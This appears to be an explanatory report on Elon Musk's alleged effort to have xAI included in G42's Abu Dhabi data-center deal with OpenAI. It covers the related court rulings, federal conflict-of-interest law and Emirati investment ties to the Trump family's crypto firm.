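On the day of the announcement, the Commerce Department confirmed that Humain could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the same quantity as G42. At two kilowatts each, those chips would fill only about 70 megawatts, or a seventh of the planned center, even if Humain gave all of them to xAI. The July 2026 exemption does not apply to the center because it covers only chips that xAI receives in the UAE.

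It is unclear how far the Saudi project has progressed. In September 2026 Humain said that its plan for more than six gigawatts in the kingdom was on schedule despite the war, and people familiar with the matter said it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Those statements concern Humain's whole building program and do not establish that the company has started work on a center for xAI or that xAI is using one.

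xAI has permission to receive chips in the Emirates but no known data center there to put them in. The embassy lists it among the country's "strategic alliances", but MGX's investment in the company might be enough to explain that. Neither xAI nor SpaceX appears to have announced a site on the campus or a lease of capacity there. The Journal's sources expected xAI to be included in the later phases, which Emirati officials are now reconsidering.

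## What the episode shows about political access

### What the court allowed and what jurors heard

The claim that Musk used political power against OpenAI came before a federal judge in March 2026, in Musk's own lawsuit. He was seeking as much as $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). Before the trial, his lawyers filed a motion in limine, asking the judge to keep the jury from hearing about his political activities, his possible ketamine use, a visit to the Burning Man festival and his relationship with a former OpenAI board member.

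Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred questions about ketamine and allowed the rest. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 25 March 2026, she wrote that Musk's political activities were relevant so far as he had tried to use political power to harm competitors like OpenAI "through projects like Stargate". She also warned the lawyers that too many questions on any of these subjects could become unduly prejudicial under Rule 403, which lets a federal judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

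It is unclear which project she meant. "Stargate" on its own usually means the American venture, which Musk attacked in January 2025. The plural "projects" could include Stargate UAE, but her ruling on his political activities does not mention the Emirates, G42 or a call. According to the published summary, the deposition testimony that Musk complained to White House officials about Stargate also concerns the American project. No sworn account by Musk of the call to G42 appears to be public.

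Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's lawyers to raise the subject but did not decide whether Musk had done what they alleged. She gave no reason in that part of her order, but in a ruling on xAI in the same order she wrote that Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives were "directly at issue". OpenAI's defense was that Musk had sued to hold back a competitor, and an attempt to use the government for the same purpose would have supported that defense.

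Another of her rulings would have made the Abu Dhabi call hard to prove. At OpenAI's request, she excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. She called it hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. She also excluded deposition testimony that quoted the article, and told both sides to follow the same approach in other disputes. Under that approach, OpenAI could not have proved the call by showing jurors the Journal's May 2025 story. It would have needed an admission from Musk or a witness who had heard him say it.

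Jurors may never have heard about either project. *Live updates*, the television station KTVU's running log of the trial, records no question about Stargate during Musk's testimony on 29 and 30 April. Piedmont Exedra's detailed account of his last day of testimony describes questions about xAI and his 2025 bid for OpenAI, but none about Stargate. Neither account is a transcript, and the log skips several days of the trial. On 29 April, OpenAI's lawyer also read repeatedly from Musk's deposition, and KTVU quoted only a little of what he read. But according to KTVU's summary of closing arguments, OpenAI's side concentrated on Musk's demand for control in 2017, the lack of conditions on his donations and the lateness of his suit. Political power was probably a minor theme, if it came up at all.

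On 18 May the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A verdict on the merits would probably not have settled what happened in Abu Dhabi either, because Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment both concerned how OpenAI's founders had treated a charity.

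### Ethics law and a call for one's own company

Federal ethics law deals more directly with what the Journal described. Musk was a special government employee for the first five months of 2025, as Gizmodo's *White House Hopes to Save Elon From Testifying in DOGE Lawsuit* notes, so a call that spring would have fallen within his service. The two most relevant rules, a criminal statute on conflicts of interest and a conduct regulation on misuse of position, both apply to special government employees.

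The statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in an official matter that affects his own finances. He must know of the financial interest, and the interests of a company he serves as an officer or director count as his own. The matter must be specific, such as a contract or an application, and its effect on his interest must be direct and predictable. Giving advice or a recommendation can count as taking part, even if someone else decides. Officials can waive the ban in some circumstances.

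Most of these conditions would be fairly easy to meet. Musk ran xAI and knew of his stake in it, and the approval of one data-center deal between named companies is a specific matter. The benefit to him was direct if he asked for xAI to be included, but less direct if he only objected to OpenAI's plan.

The hard part would be showing that he acted as a government official. A call to G42 about joining its project looks like something xAI's chief executive would do, and it was not a step in any government decision. His complaints to Sacks and other White House aides fit the statute better, because an adviser who urges colleagues to change or refuse a deal may be taking part in the decision. Musk could answer that he approached them as any chief executive might. In a lawsuit over his powers, the government has argued that he was not in charge of major policies at the Department of Government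 Efficiency. A smaller official role would make it easier for him to argue that he spoke only as a businessman.

The conduct regulation, 5 CFR 2635.702, fits the alleged call better. It forbids employees to use public office for private gain, including by using their position or any authority associated with it to coerce or induce someone to provide a benefit. An investigator would ask whether Musk used his government role to get a place for xAI, and would not have to show that he took part in the decision about the chips.

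Proving that Musk misused his public office would depend on what he said to G42, which no one has published. The case would be strong if he told the company that he would advise Trump against the deal. But the rule covers only the use of public office, so if he only predicted Trump's reaction, he could say that he knew Trump's views as a donor and friend and never invoked his office.

The regulation also has little force against someone who has left government. The usual penalty is discipline by the employing agency, up to dismissal, and Musk's service ended within days of the Journal's story. The criminal statute still applies to his conduct during that service, but a violation would be harder to prove than a breach of the regulation.

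While Musk served, the White House relied heavily on him to police himself. In February 2025 Leavitt told reporters that Musk would excuse himself if his cost-cutting work raised a conflict with his companies. That assurance did not clearly cover a foreign chip deal, which was not part of that work. It is unclear whether any ethics official, inspector general or prosecutor examined the call.

### Other routes to the president

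Musk had his campaign donations and his official role, but the other parties to the deal also had connections to the president. Washington had to decide whether the Emirates would get large numbers of chips, and G42 had to decide which American company would use them first. Musk was mainly trying to change G42's choice of company, while the Emirati money mattered mostly for Washington's decision on the chips.

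OpenAI's best connection to Trump was the American Stargate, which he had announced himself. An attack on OpenAI's building plans was therefore also an attack on one of his showpieces. The Abu Dhabi site extended the same program abroad. OpenAI called it the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, its scheme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments, according to TechRepublic's *Musk Tried to Torpedo OpenAI UAE Deal Unless His Company Was Included*. The deal also brought Emirati investment to the United States, which Trump could present as his own success. Because the president already had reasons to want the project, Altman needed personal favor less than Musk did.

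The Emirati government made its main offer, the $1.4 trillion investment pledge, in public. Governments often trade market access for investment, and whether or not the terms were good, the promised benefit was to the American economy.

Emirati money also went to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm partly owned by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. About two weeks before the Gulf tour, the president's son Eric took part in an announcement at a Dubai conference that a state-backed Emirati firm would use World Liberty's digital coins for a $2 billion deal, Hvistendahl and colleagues reported. The firm, Sheikh Tahnoon's fund MGX, was buying a stake in the crypto exchange Binance. The coins are stablecoins, each meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for every coin, invests it and keeps the interest. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn about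 $80 million a year as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

In September 2025, the New York Times examined the coin transaction and the chip agreement together and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in exchange for the other. Early in 2026, the Wall Street Journal disclosed a second, more direct tie. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied that the investment was connected to the administration's chip decisions and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in it.

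The Times reached its finding before the $500 million stake became public, so the finding does not establish what the stake was for. The timing does not show an exchange either. Tahnoon had wanted chips for years, and an investor might buy into the president's family business for general goodwill or profit, without asking for anything specific. But the purchase made Tahnoon, who chaired G42, a business partner of the president's family while he was seeking the president's approval. That is a serious conflict of interest even if nobody made a bargain. The conflict-of-interest statute that might apply to Musk exempts the president, but it does apply to Witkoff, as a government employee, for any matter he worked on.

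These ties may also help explain why G42 did not give in to Musk. If he told the company that Trump would refuse, its chairman, Tahnoon, could have checked with the White House himself, as he had met Trump in the Oval Office in March. There is no public evidence that he checked, but a company with no contacts there would have found the warning much harder to ignore.

None of this money explains why G42 chose OpenAI over xAI. Tahnoon had invested in both, and World Liberty's owners would have gained from the coin deal whichever company opened the first data center.

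### Musk's other deals on the Gulf tour

Musk had more success with other business on the same trip. SpaceX won approval for Starlink in Saudi Arabia, and Neuralink secured a clinical trial in Abu Dhabi. Neither company disclosed its terms. SpaceX was also discussing internet service with the state-owned airline Emirates, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hvistendahl and colleagues. Musk said in Riyadh that he would like his tunneling firm to work in Saudi Arabia. His brother Kimbal, who was on the White House's invitation list for the Riyadh lunch, had recently announced drone light shows in Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

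Musk might have won this business without a government post, since the Dubai investment firm Vy Capital had already backed at least five of his companies and SpaceX was launching satellites for the UAE. Hvistendahl and colleagues do not claim that he used his office to get the new deals. But he announced the Starlink approval while traveling with the president, and a Gulf official considering a request from one of his companies would have known that he sat in on cabinet meetings.

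Gulf governments could also seek influence in Washington through Musk. Matthew Hedges, a Durham University researcher who studies the Emirati security services, told the same reporters that Gulf intelligence agencies would probably look for people who could reach the president and faced few security checks. He considered Musk and his family prime targets. If he is right, Gulf governments had reasons to do business with Musk that had little to do with satellites or brain implants, and could cultivate him while turning him down on the data center.

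Starlink's Saudi approval was up to the Saudi authorities. The Abu Dhabi data center also needed Washington's consent, and Musk asked to join the project after the customer had chosen a competitor. His success with the other deals suggests that his standing in the Gulf was still good in May 2025, and that G42 rejected this request without wanting to break with him.

### Limits on Musk, or dependence on Trump

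The episode can be read as evidence that Musk's influence as an adviser had limits. He was a major donor who also worked for the government, and he wanted his company included in the deal but did not succeed. This reading fits the outcome well and counts against the idea that he could get whatever he wanted from the administration.

Musk seems to have failed because the people who resisted him had their own reasons to want the deal. Sacks and Trump wanted an announcement during the tour, OpenAI wanted its site, and the Emirates wanted chips. No ethics official is known to have told Musk to stay out, and none of the reports describes a rule that stopped him. He might have succeeded against a company with weaker allies, or in February, when his standing was higher. If the Journal's July account is right, he did get part of what he wanted.

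The other reading is that approval depended on personal access to Trump, and that OpenAI won because its side had more of it. This explains why the warning to G42 was plausible. In an ordinary export case, officials from Commerce and other departments review an application under written rules, and a competitor who said "the president won't allow it" would sound absurd. Here, everyone involved treated Trump's personal view as decisive, which also helps explain why the companies and the Emirati government put so much effort into courting him.

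Political access cannot explain everything. The Biden administration had also approved chips for G42, without any known Emirati stake in a Trump family business, so there was a policy case for selling to the Emirates. One argument was that they would otherwise buy from Chinese suppliers. The licensing process also continued after May 2025, and G42 at first got permission for far fewer chips than it wanted. G42 may also have preferred OpenAI simply because ChatGPT was the better-known product.

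The rule of July 2026 gave xAI the same treatment as OpenAI, even though Musk and Trump had fallen out in public in June 2025. This is only partial evidence that chip permissions didn't simply follow the president's friendships, because the two men had made up before the rule was issued. PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*, published in May 2026, links to a story that lists Musk among the passengers on Trump's plane to China. Officials may have included xAI because it was a large American developer, because its owner was back in favor, or for both reasons.

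The second reading better fits how the deal was made. Musk could not control the president's decision, but his failure does not show that the decision was safe from private influence. A stronger safeguard would have been a published standard for which companies and countries received chips, applied by officials with no stake in the outcome. G42 could then have checked Musk's warning against the rules and would not have needed its own access to the White House.
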